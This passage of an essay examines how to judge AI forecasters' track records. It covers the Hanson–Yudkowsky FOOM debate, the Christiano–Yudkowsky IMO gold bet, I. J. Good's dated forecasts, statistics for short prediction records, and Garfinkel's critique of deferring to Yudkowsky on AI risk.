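Adding topics changes the score again. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky on many things, thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on "overall optimism", meaning how far and how fast AI would progress. Hanson had based a forecast of about 300 years on researchers' estimates of how far their fields had come towards human-level performance. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, estimated that reasoning by analogy had come 5% of the way in 20 years. In 2022 Christiano gave one of OpenAI's models ten puzzles of the kind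 she had worked on, and it got nine right. Including this topic would put Yudkowsky ahead by three to two. But Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky's picture of about nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less likely than it had in 2008, and including that would tie the score at three all.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky had been right about more of the 2008 disagreements overall, but had no clear advantage on FOOM itself. This seems reasonable, but a total is not very useful here, because the topics that matter for judging how fast AI will improve differ from those that matter for judging whether one project will dominate.

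### What counts as a track record?

During an argument with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky had already claimed that "I came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate" when compared with how history went. He suggested that Christiano could start to build "a track record like this" by making bold predictions about the next five years.

Jotto999 (2022) replied in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that nothing in that claim was a forecasting track record. Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who warns that a recession is coming, says nobody can know when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. To earn credit, forecasters would need to register clear predictions with probabilities in advance, and enough of them to rule out luck.

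Jotto999 originally wrote that Yudkowsky had several times "claimed" a great forecasting record. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, thought this was an exaggeration, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also defended the comparison with Hanson. He remembered Yudkowsky as being among the people most inclined to think AI was important and coming soon, and said events had moved in that direction. Davis agreed that some of Hanson's predictions had failed, but didn't think this gave Yudkowsky a track record. He wrote that explaining afterwards why your own view was "less surprised" is not much harder than rationalising the view in the first place.

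Yudkowsky's reply in the same discussion contains a small example of the problem. In April 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had cut about five years from their estimate of when a weak form of general AI would arrive. Yudkowsky mocked them on Twitter and asked what their forecast would look like in three more years. A month later, the estimate fell by about as much again. He called this a "successful advance prediction" because his question had implied that they would have to change their minds again.

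Eli Tyre, another commenter, pointed out that if the estimate had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said that he had only asked a question, and most people would have forgotten the tweet. A commenter called artifex added that the prediction was easy because such estimates often move by five years either way. Artifex later reported that a Metaculus estimate was 2036 in July 2022, 2043 that September, and 2038 later on. Someone who predicts only that an estimate will fall by five years at some point has a good chance of being right, even if the estimate ends up where it started.

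Jotto999's rules may still exclude some valuable predictions. Donald Hobson imagined someone in 1970 predicting more future progress in computers than in rockets. This person would clearly have been right, but the prediction is hard to turn into a single question without losing its meaning. Jotto999 suggested using several questions, such as how many people would own a computer, how many would have flown in a rocket, and how far the costs of computing and of reaching space would fall. Hanson and Yudkowsky could have done the same in 2008, for example by giving probabilities that the best AI of 2020 would use Cyc's facts, that it would cost more than $1 million to train, and that the three leading projects would use the same basic design.

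It seems best to treat the debate as evidence about both men's judgement, and to call it a track record only when saying which claims have been settled and how. Anyone who dismisses Yudkowsky's successes as too vague to count should also dismiss his equally vague mistakes.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one prediction that met most of Jotto999's conditions. This was hard because both expected fairly ordinary progress in the near future. Yudkowsky offered some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. But Christiano didn't expect that to happen until after people had faced the main dangers from AI.

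They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very difficult problems worth seven points each. About 8% of contestants win gold. Christiano set out the forecasts in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*:

- Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold, within its time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025.
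- Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano emailed him and then announced that he would treat this as exactly 16%.
- Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. This usually meant problem 6, with exceptions that depended on the branch of mathematics. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this.

Even these terms left room for argument. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, which would have allowed an AI built months after that year's contest. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that his prediction was about an AI built before the contest. When a trader there asked whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, Christiano said he would judge only on the 2025 contest. He settled both points before anyone knew the result,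 which nobody can now do for the 2008 debate.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver standard with 28 points, but they needed two to three days of computation, and Christiano had said in advance that nobody would get credit for a silver. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that DeepMind's new system reached gold in July 2025, solving five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour limit and scoring 35 points out of 42. The contest's own coordinators graded the answers, though they did not check the system. OpenAI announced the same score, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, but three former medallists graded its answers instead of official graders. According to a comment on Christiano's post, the market resolved to "yes" and he confirmed the result.

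Yudkowsky therefore won, but not by much. The likelihood ratio is 0.16 / 0.08, or 2. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better understanding of AI should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one at most, and someone who had favoured Christiano by three to one should still favour him by three to two. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano had said in advance that Yudkowsky would gain one *bit* of credit (a factor of two) if an AI won gold, and that he himself would gain an eighth of a bit if none did.

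This is why it mattered to replace "at least 16%" with an exact number. A higher probability would have earned Yudkowsky more credit for a gold, but it would also have cost him more if there had been none:

| Yudkowsky's forecast | If an AI wins gold | If no AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2.0 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |
| 30% | 3.8 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 1.3 to 1 for Christiano |
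| 50% | 6.3 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 1.8 to 1 for Christiano |

If he had been able to keep the wording "at least 16%", he could have suggested after a gold that he really meant 50%, and after a failure that he meant 16%.

Both forecasts also did much worse than a coin flip, with Brier scores of about 0.71 (0.84²) for Yudkowsky and 0.85 (0.92²) for Christiano. One reader of Christiano's post had given 30%, which scores 0.49, and another said that most people working in deep learning would probably give more than 16%. The result therefore favours Yudkowsky over Christiano, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky was good at predicting progress in mathematics. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reports that prediction markets had also underestimated this progress, with odds that made a gold in 2025 unlikely.

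Even a ratio of two may be too high. Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, readers should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano himself. After a reader objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question, Christiano moved this to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable for readers not to change their minds much. He described the forecast as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

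Winning gold also depends on the year's problems. Christiano had warned that some years suit machines much better than others, which is partly why he thought AI was twice as likely to win gold as to solve the hardest problem. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes the 2025 gold as simply realising a potential that existing models already had. One publicly available model had solved a medium-difficulty problem from the same contest when allowed four attempts. Both companies' systems missed problem 6, which is meant to be the hardest, as Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. So although Christiano lost on gold that year, his more confident forecast, that AI was unlikely to solve the hardest problem, was on the right side.

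Christiano had expected the gold medal to change his views about AI more than his view of Yudkowsky. He wrote in advance that it might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. A surprising event can justify a large change in one's forecast without justifying more trust in whoever was slightly less surprised by it.

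### What later evidence changes

The Olympiad results also give some support to both sides of the older debate. Google and OpenAI announced their results within days of each other, with the same score and the same five problems solved. Hanson would expect this if rival projects keep learning similar things at about the same time. But both companies said their methods were more general than those of DeepMind's specialised 2024 systems, which fits Yudkowsky's belief that human-level systems would be able to handle many subjects. Luong and Lockhart say they gave their system a collection of high-quality solutions to learn from, so human knowledge was still useful, as Hanson had argued.

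None of this reverses any of 1a3orn's five clearer verdicts, but other verdicts have changed over time. In 2017 a program called AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that an AI with the right design could do without accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that it was very weak evidence, because he had always allowed for fast progress by narrow tools. By 2023 the most general AI systems were language models trained on a large share of everything people had written, and 1a3orn thought Hanson might be slightly ahead. Someone judging the question in 2017 would probably have sided with Yudkowsky.

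Opinions about small teams changed even faster. In May 2022 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued against Christiano that a team of about ten could still work at the frontier of AI. He recalled that OpenAI had only about 30 staff when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3. Ten months later Davis counted about 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and Habryka said he had become less confident. But he also thought AI coding tools were just becoming good enough for a small, well-organised team to overtake much larger companies.

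That possibility matters more now that Anthropic says Claude writes over 80% of its merged code. 1a3orn had to judge whether AI improvements would be shared by looking at human engineers, because the AI systems of 2023 were not independent enough to exchange knowledge or improve themselves. If AI systems begin to make most of the important discoveries in AI, and companies keep those discoveries secret, Yudkowsky's prediction that improvements would stay local could look much better in 2030 than it did in 2023. If competitors keep matching each other within days, the evidence on that question will favor Hanson even more.

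## How much can a handful of predictions show about a forecaster?

The Olympiad result favoured Yudkowsky over Christiano by a likelihood ratio of two. When a forecaster has several resolved predictions, an evaluator can multiply their likelihood ratios, provided the predictions are independent, meaning that knowing how one turned out doesn't help anyone guess the others. Few AI experts have left more than a handful of resolvable predictions, and a handful usually gives a small combined ratio.

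### Four hits in five

Suppose that good forecasters are right about 80% of the things they predict and ordinary forecasters about 60%. An expert has made five predictions, and four came true. A hit is 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, times as likely from a good forecaster as from an ordinary one, and a miss is 0.2/0.4, or half, as likely. For four hits and a miss, the likelihood ratio is

(4/3)⁴ × 1/2 ≈ 1.6.

Getting four out of five predictions right is weaker evidence than the single Olympiad result, because an ordinary forecaster will do at least that well about a third of the time.

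The conclusion also depends on how common good forecasters are. If one expert in five is good, the odds before anyone looks at the record are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.6 gives about 0.4, which is a probability of 28%, so this expert is still probably an ordinary forecaster. The same hit rate over a longer record is much stronger evidence:

| Record | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the expert is good |
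|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 1.6 | 28% |
| 20 of 25 | 9.9 | 71% |
| 40 of 50 | 97 | 96% |

In a record of five predictions, the verdict on a single one can roughly double or halve the estimated chance that the expert is good. On the same assumptions, that chance is 13% with three hits, 28% with four and 51% with five. If one of the five predictions is a vague remark with two reasonable readings, the result may depend on which reading the evaluator chooses.

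Evaluators also tend to notice experts because of their successes. If 20 ordinary forecasters make five predictions each, there is about an 80% chance that at least one gets all five right. A perfect record of five gives a likelihood ratio of 4.2, but an evaluator who picks the luckiest of the 20 and then calculates that ratio ignores the other 19 records.

### How many predictions a test needs

A standard statistical test sets a higher bar. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an expert's true hit rate is 60% or something else. The usual convention allows a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting 60%, counting errors in both directions, and asks for an 80% chance of noticing if the true rate is 80%. The number of independent predictions this takes is

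*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 42.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much luck affects a single prediction. The difference between the two hit rates is squared in the denominator, so small differences in skill take a great many predictions to detect:

| True hit rate, tested against 60% | Independent predictions needed |
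|---|---|
| 90% | 16 |
| 80% | 42 |
| 70% | 180 |
| 65% | 740 |

These figures assume the evaluator already knows that 60% is the rate to beat. To compare two experts whose rates are both unknown, the evaluator needs about 80 predictions from each to tell 80% from 60%.

Almost no AI expert has 42 independent predictions that anyone has resolved. A shorter record still has some use, because someone who has to choose between two experts today can use a ratio of 1.6, but they should expect to choose wrongly quite often.

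### Shrinking a short record towards the average

Instead of asking whether an expert is good or ordinary, an evaluator can estimate the expert's hit rate directly. The raw rate of 80% is a poor estimate if it comes from only five predictions, because luck will have pushed some forecasters up and others down. The usual correction, called *shrinkage*, moves the estimate towards the average for similar forecasters:

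estimate = (*k* × group average + hits) / (*k* + predictions).

Here *k* is the weight of the group average, measured in predictions. If the group average is 60% and *k* is 20, four hits in five give (12 + 4)/25, or 64%. Forty hits in 50 give (12 + 40)/70, or 74%. A forecaster with five hits in five gets an estimate of 68%, and one with 35 hits in 50 gets 67%, although their raw hit rates are 100% and 70%.

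The right value of *k* depends on how much forecasters' true hit rates vary. A value of 20 fits a group whose rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 22 points, *k* would be about 4, and the estimate for four hits in five would be 71% instead of 64%. Nobody has enough long records from AI experts to say which standard deviation is closer to the truth, so it is sensible to try more than one value of *k*.

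The choice of group matters too. An evaluator in 1970 could have compared Simon with other founders of AI, with computer scientists in general, or with everyone who makes ten-year predictions about technology, and these groups may have had quite different averages.

### Why hit rates need a baseline

Forecasters can raise their hit rate by predicting easy things. Suppose one expert gets four out of five predictions right, but a simple rule, such as extending the recent trend, would have given each event a 90% chance. If the rule's probabilities were right, anyone who predicted those five events had about a 92% chance of getting at least four right. Another expert gets only three out of five right, but the rule gave each of those events a 20% chance. On the same assumption, the chance of getting at least three right by luck was only about 6%. The second expert's record is much more impressive,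 despite the lower hit rate.

Brier scores have the same problem, so Tetlock's results for borders and nuclear weapons can't be compared directly. Dividing each score by its own baseline doesn't solve it because, as MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?*, this also changes how much a forecaster's skill can affect the result. He concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events.

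Comparing two people is much simpler when they have given probabilities for the same events, because the evaluator can multiply the likelihood ratios for the separate events. Comparing their total *log scores* is equivalent. A log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so the difference between two people's totals is the logarithm of the combined likelihood ratio. The penalty for false certainty has no limit, since someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity.

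### I. J. Good's four forecasts

I. J. Good made at least four forecasts of extremely capable machines, and all the forecast dates have passed. The forecasts appeared in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) and *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). Muehlhauser gives the exact date from the 1970 paper.

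| Year | Good's wording | Implied date | Condition or hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain in "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1972–1989 | Only if it happens within 100 years, which he thought "odds on" |
| 1962 | An "explosive development in science"; "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | 1978 | "My expectations may be wrong"; machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it doesn't |
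| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century" | By the end of 2000 | "More probable than not" |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10" | 1984–2004 | No probability for the range |

Four failures look like strong evidence of overconfidence. Suppose an overconfident forecaster's predictions fail 70% of the time and a sound forecaster's fail 30% of the time. One failure then gives a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3. Multiplying the ratios for four failures gives (7/3)⁴, or about 30. If both kinds of forecaster were equally common, one failure would mean a 70% chance that Good was overconfident, and four would mean a 97% chance.

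The larger figure is wrong because the forecasts are not independent. An ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, had not appeared by 2004, so it can't have appeared by 2000 or 1978. Once we know that the 1970 forecast failed, the 1962 and 1965 forecasts were certain to fail, whichever kind of forecaster Good was. Those two forecasts therefore each have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the total stays at 7/3.

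The 1959 forecast has a slightly different target, a really useful artificial brain. Good expected it and the explosion at about the same time, because he thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to the size at which machines could begin to design better machines. Under a looser reading, today's language models might count as really useful artificial brains. Good would then have been right that they would arrive within a century, but his date would have been more than 30 years too early. The forecast is conditional on such a brain arriving by 2059, so it is void if none does.

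The forecasts also share some of their reasoning. Good based the 1965 article on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished the first draft in April 1963, so it dates from about the same time as the 1962 forecast. The abstract of the 1970 paper cites "a previously published argument" for expecting such a machine within a few decades.

Even 2.3 may be too high, because Good wasn't very confident. If "more probable than not" meant 55%, a sound forecaster would have failed 45% of the time, not 30%, and the ratio would be 0.70/0.45, or about 1.6. The 1959 forecast is also weaker than it looks, because it combines two uncertain claims. If Good thought success within the century was 60% likely and, given success, his range of dates was 80% likely, then he thought a useful brain between 1972 and 1989 was only 48% likely.

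The repeated forecasts do add information about how Good changed his mind. Between 1962 and 1970, he moved his central date 16 years later, from 1978 to 1994. He may have begun to doubt the 1978 date by 1965. In his article that year, he expected the achievements of people working closely with machines "by say 1980" to attract large grants for further development, which suggests that he thought the ultraintelligent machine would come after that. A forecaster who revises a date in this way may be more trustworthy than one who keeps repeating it, but the revisions don't count as three more failures or cancel the one.

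An evaluator could learn more about Good's judgement from his predictions about other things. In the 1965 article, he wrote that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses a second by 1980. The Cray-1, one of the fastest computers of that time, ran at about 80 million, so this prediction also failed, and he had made it with more confidence. On the other hand, he thought the first ultraintelligent machine was likely to use a very large artificial neural network, to work in a highly parallel way and to have great facility with language. No such machine exists to check this against, but today's most capable AI systems fit the description well. In 1962 he also wrote that if machine intelligence did have a ceiling, machines might translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. An evaluator would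 have to list all such claims before checking any of them.

Many records contain predictions that are related without being nested like Good's. A rough way to allow for this is to calculate the *effective number* of predictions:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between their outcomes. Ten predictions with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.7 independent ones. Making more predictions of the same kind soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is about 3.3. An expert who makes a hundred predictions that all depend on whether language models keep improving may never have the 42 independent results that the standard test requires.

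### How many questions it takes to find skilled forecasters

Forecasting tournaments avoid many of these difficulties because everyone answers the same questions with probabilities, but they still need a surprising number of questions to identify the better forecaster. Suppose every event in a tournament has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. After five questions, the forecaster who says 70% has the better Brier score only 53% of the time. This rises to 84% after 100 questions, and it takes about 230 to reach 95%.

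Simulations with many contestants give similar results. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), the mathematician David Aldous assigned each simulated contestant a typical gap between their probabilities and the true ones. Tournaments of 100 questions were too short to reliably show differences in long-term accuracy, because the randomness of the events was "overwhelming".

*Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) reports a similar exercise with forecasts from a real contest on the tournament's 64 matches. The researchers assumed that the winner's probabilities were exactly right, then simulated contests of different lengths by drawing matches at random. The winner would have needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of coming first again. If the third-placed forecaster's probabilities had been the right ones instead, that forecaster would have needed about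 1,024 matches for the same chance of coming first. At 64 matches every four years, that is nine World Cups for the winner and 16 for the third-placed forecaster. Coming first in a whole field is harder than beating one rival, but the researchers concluded that telling two very good forecasters apart would also take hundreds of matches.

Contests can even favour forecasters who are lucky or misreport their beliefs over skilled, honest ones. In simulations for *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), some skilled forecasters took the question on which they were closest to 50% and randomly changed their answer to 0% or 100%. They did best, followed by lucky unskilled forecasters, then skilled forecasters who reported what they believed. An extreme answer usually lowers a forecaster's score on average, but it raises the chance of the exceptional score needed to win. MacKay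 gives the same reason for not offering a single prize to the winner.

An AI expert who says that something will certainly happen, and turns out to be right, gets more public attention than one who said 60%. So a famous success is weaker evidence of skill than the same success from someone the evaluator chose before knowing the outcome.

Real tournaments have nevertheless found people with lasting skill. Aldous quotes an account of one tournament whose organisers put each year's top performers into elite teams. These *superforecasters* stayed highly accurate for two more years "across hundreds of questions", although their scores would have been expected to fall back towards the average if they had just been lucky. This is compatible with the simulations, because the top group contains many more skilled people than the rest of the field even if the person who finishes first was mostly lucky.

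### What else predicts skill

Waiting for hundreds of questions to resolve is impractical, particularly if they concern events decades away, so researchers have looked for quicker signs of forecasting skill. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Petrov, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed short tests that choose each task based on how the person has done so far. In a separate set of data, scores on the selected tests were highly related to later forecasting accuracy. An organisation could therefore get some idea of who the good forecasters are before any questions resolve.

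Experts who have died can't take the tests, and most living ones are unlikely to take them just to help an evaluator. It is also uncertain whether test scores would predict the accuracy of forecasts about human-level AI, because nobody can yet compare the two.

Written reasons are more promising for old records, since Good, Simon and Dreyfus all explained their views at length. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) studies the explanations people write during forecasting tournaments. Its main analysis covers forecasters with at least five forecasts in the previous season and five in the current one that came with explanations of ten words or more. The researchers chose this minimum to balance including many people against getting stable measurements. Without any minimum, they had to fill in missing values for people with little history. So even a method that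 looks at reasons works better with several examples from each person.

Old essays also differ from tournament explanations in ways that could mislead readers. People wrote the essays to persuade, and hindsight can make their arguments look better or worse than they did at the time, as may have happened when Muehlhauser read Dreyfus.

### What denser records of AI forecasts show

Organised AI forecasting has produced larger sets of resolved questions only in the past few years. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed how well the site's combined forecasts had done.

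Across all the questions, he found no evidence that the forecasters had expected progress to be faster or slower than it was, because errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. The forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test problems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, but this error was small enough to be due to chance. The overall result therefore hid the underestimate of benchmark performance, the error that matters most to AI forecasts.

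Prieto himself doubted whether some of the other measures had much to do with AI. One tracked the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another counted new papers over about six months, and conference deadlines could easily affect the count. Most of the questions resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out or very soon afterwards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

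About 70% of the combined forecasts did better than spreading probability evenly over the range of possible answers. The average log score, on a scale where that even spread scores zero, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions on Metaculus that asked for a number. This gap does not show that Metaculus forecasters are worse at AI than at other subjects, because the two averages cover different sets of events, which is the problem MacKay warned about. Prieto allowed that the AI questions might have been harder. He found no strong evidence that accuracy got worse with longer horizons, but he compared forecasts of less than a year with forecasts of about two years, and both are much shorter than Good's 20 years.

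Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey for 2025 also covers questions that asked for numbers. Participants could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer:

| What participants forecast for 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 149 |
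| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 62% | 82% | 70% of 130 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% of 132 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% of 111 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% of 111 |

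About 77% of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% that participants were aiming for. But the ranges covered only seven outcomes. When revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, 47 people's ranges missed for the same reason. The 906 ranges are good evidence of what these people believed, but they are little better than seven results as a test of whether such people are well calibrated in general.

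The survey also allows a test of whether a year of short-term results can help settle a long-term dispute. Half of the participants expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the rest expected this to happen later. On the benchmark questions, the later group averaged slightly higher, 0.06 against −0.01, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39).

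People can disagree completely about the 2030s and still expect nearly the same benchmark scores next year. Epoch AI gives the example of two researchers, Ege Erdil and *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland. Lifland expects human-level AI much sooner than Erdil does, and they differ mainly over how much high benchmark scores matter. If a result is equally probable under two views, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand such results would favour neither. To judge which researcher to trust about the 2030s, an evaluator needs questions on which their short-term forecasts differ.

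Individual rankings are more suggestive. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the *Bio Anchors* report, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. If the ranking were pure luck, any given person would have about a 3% chance of finishing in the top 14 out of 421. But Epoch AI chose these two as examples of well-qualified participants, and may have thought of them partly because they had done well.

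The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Prieto found similar underestimation for benchmarks on Metaculus, and Epoch AI mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much AI could help people with dangerous biological work. The AI Digest participants came closer on most benchmarks, but they were unusually optimistic about the speed of progress, and their forecasts for cybersecurity and revenue were still far too low.

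Agreement between separate groups of forecasters is more informative than asking the same group more questions, because different people are less likely to share a mistaken assumption. The groups were still forecasting the same burst of progress, so their errors are partly correlated, and their forecasts might all be too high if progress slowed. For judging one expert, these results are mainly useful as the source of the group average in the shrinkage formula. With *k* at 20, that average has four times the weight of the expert's own record of five predictions.

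## How much should a mixed record count against a forecaster?

Likelihood ratios and shrinkage both rely on a fair sample of a forecaster's predictions. In public arguments, people more often see a list chosen by a critic or an admirer. They then have to decide how much *deference* the forecaster deserves, meaning how far to move their own estimate towards the forecaster's because of who holds it.

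The fullest argument of this kind concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose April 2022 essay, known as "Death with Dignity", treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. That June, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on this question more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel put the risk this century in the low to middle single-digit percentages. He worried that new members of the effective altruism movement were adopting a much higher figure out of respect for Yudkowsky, and that this could distort how they spent money and chose careers.

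### Garfinkel's examples

Garfinkel thought two of Yudkowsky's predictions had clearly failed. Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, to arrive "no later than 2010", and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed that sometime between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans.

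Three more examples were open to dispute. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had been confident that AI would advance in a sudden jump and need little computing power. By the early 2010s he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thought had large gaps. He had also relied on *coherence arguments*, which start from a theorem that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising a single numerical score. Critics replied that the theorem is little help in predicting how real AI systems will behave. Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

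Some of the examples look less extreme in the original wording. Garfinkel left out the 2001 forecast's warning that it was "only a guess". He also wrote that Yudkowsky had suggested that economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. But according to his own footnote, Hanson had raised that number, and Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right" except for a late stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel noted that even ten orders of magnitude would be a very extreme prediction. He had warned that he was summarising some long works from memory, and put the chance that he would later want to correct something at about 50%.

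The critic said openly that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought cherry-picking was normally bad practice, even with a warning, but hoped it was fair when readers already respected someone highly and that person often mentioned his own successes. This is a good defence if the aim is to refute a claim that Yudkowsky is hardly ever wrong, since a few serious failures can do that however the critic found them. But cherry-picked examples don't help anyone estimate how often he is wrong.

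### What a list of failures leaves out

A list of failures means little without the total number of predictions and the confidence behind each. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 50 independent predictions at 80% should get about ten wrong, so a critic who wanted five failures could almost certainly find them. The same five failures would be damning if the forecaster had been 99% sure every time:

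| Stated confidence | Expected failures in 50 | Chance of at least two | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 72% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 9% | 0.01% |

An overconfident forecaster who also says 80% but is right only 60% of the time should make about 20 errors, so a critic is practically certain to find five. A critic would find five errors from a calibrated forecaster with probability 0.98, so the likelihood ratio in favour of overconfidence is 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02. The list is therefore almost no evidence of overconfidence.

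Nobody knows which row of the table describes Yudkowsky, because he gave no probabilities for most of the predictions on Garfinkel's list and nobody has counted the rest. "Only a guess" sounds like the confidence level in the first row, or lower. In 1999 he was certain that people would misuse nanotechnology, which sounds like the last row, though that claim was conditional on nanotechnology arriving.

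One commenter on Garfinkel's post claimed to be able to write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism. If that is true, such a list can't distinguish Yudkowsky from other leading figures in the movement. Testing the claim would mean spending the same number of hours searching the early writings of several comparable people, which neither the commenter nor Garfinkel did.

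### Does a prediction made at twenty still count?

The two clear failures are also the oldest. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he last revised the essay on nanotechnology, and a commenter who worked at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, said Yudkowsky had written most of it at 17. Another commenter compared using it to digging up an old school essay, and said that in high school he himself had believed any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Yudkowsky says on his website that he no longer holds the opinions he published in 2001 or earlier.

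Garfinkel included the example anyway, for several reasons. The belief closely resembled Yudkowsky's present one, since both hold that an emerging technology will soon kill everyone. It was also a more considered view than a teenager's school essay, and had helped to motivate the founding of Yudkowsky's institute. Garfinkel also thought that people tend to keep the style of thinking they had in their early twenties, even though the quality improves.

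The commenter from MIRI drew the opposite lesson from the comparison with other students, and thought worse of someone who holds an alarming belief and does nothing about it. But acting on a belief shows that it was sincere, not that it was well founded.

Disavowing a prediction doesn't remove it from someone's track record, as another commenter pointed out. But it may affect how much weight the failure should carry in judging them today, particularly if they can explain what went wrong. Yudkowsky had written at length about his early errors, but Garfinkel thought these essays mostly explained why he had been slow to worry about AI, and couldn't find one on what the failed nanotechnology forecast had taught him about forecasting. The best example anyone offered in reply was a passage in which Yudkowsky mentions "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had expected "nanowar, before 2015".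 A sympathetic reader took this as a plain admission of error. Yudkowsky does admit the error there, but he says little about how he now guards against repeating it.

Garfinkel used old predictions partly because their outcomes are clearer, but they are the weakest evidence of Yudkowsky's current judgement. His recent predictions are better evidence, though people who share his views don't accept that he was wrong. The two clear failures also come from the same few years and the same belief that technology was about to accelerate, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

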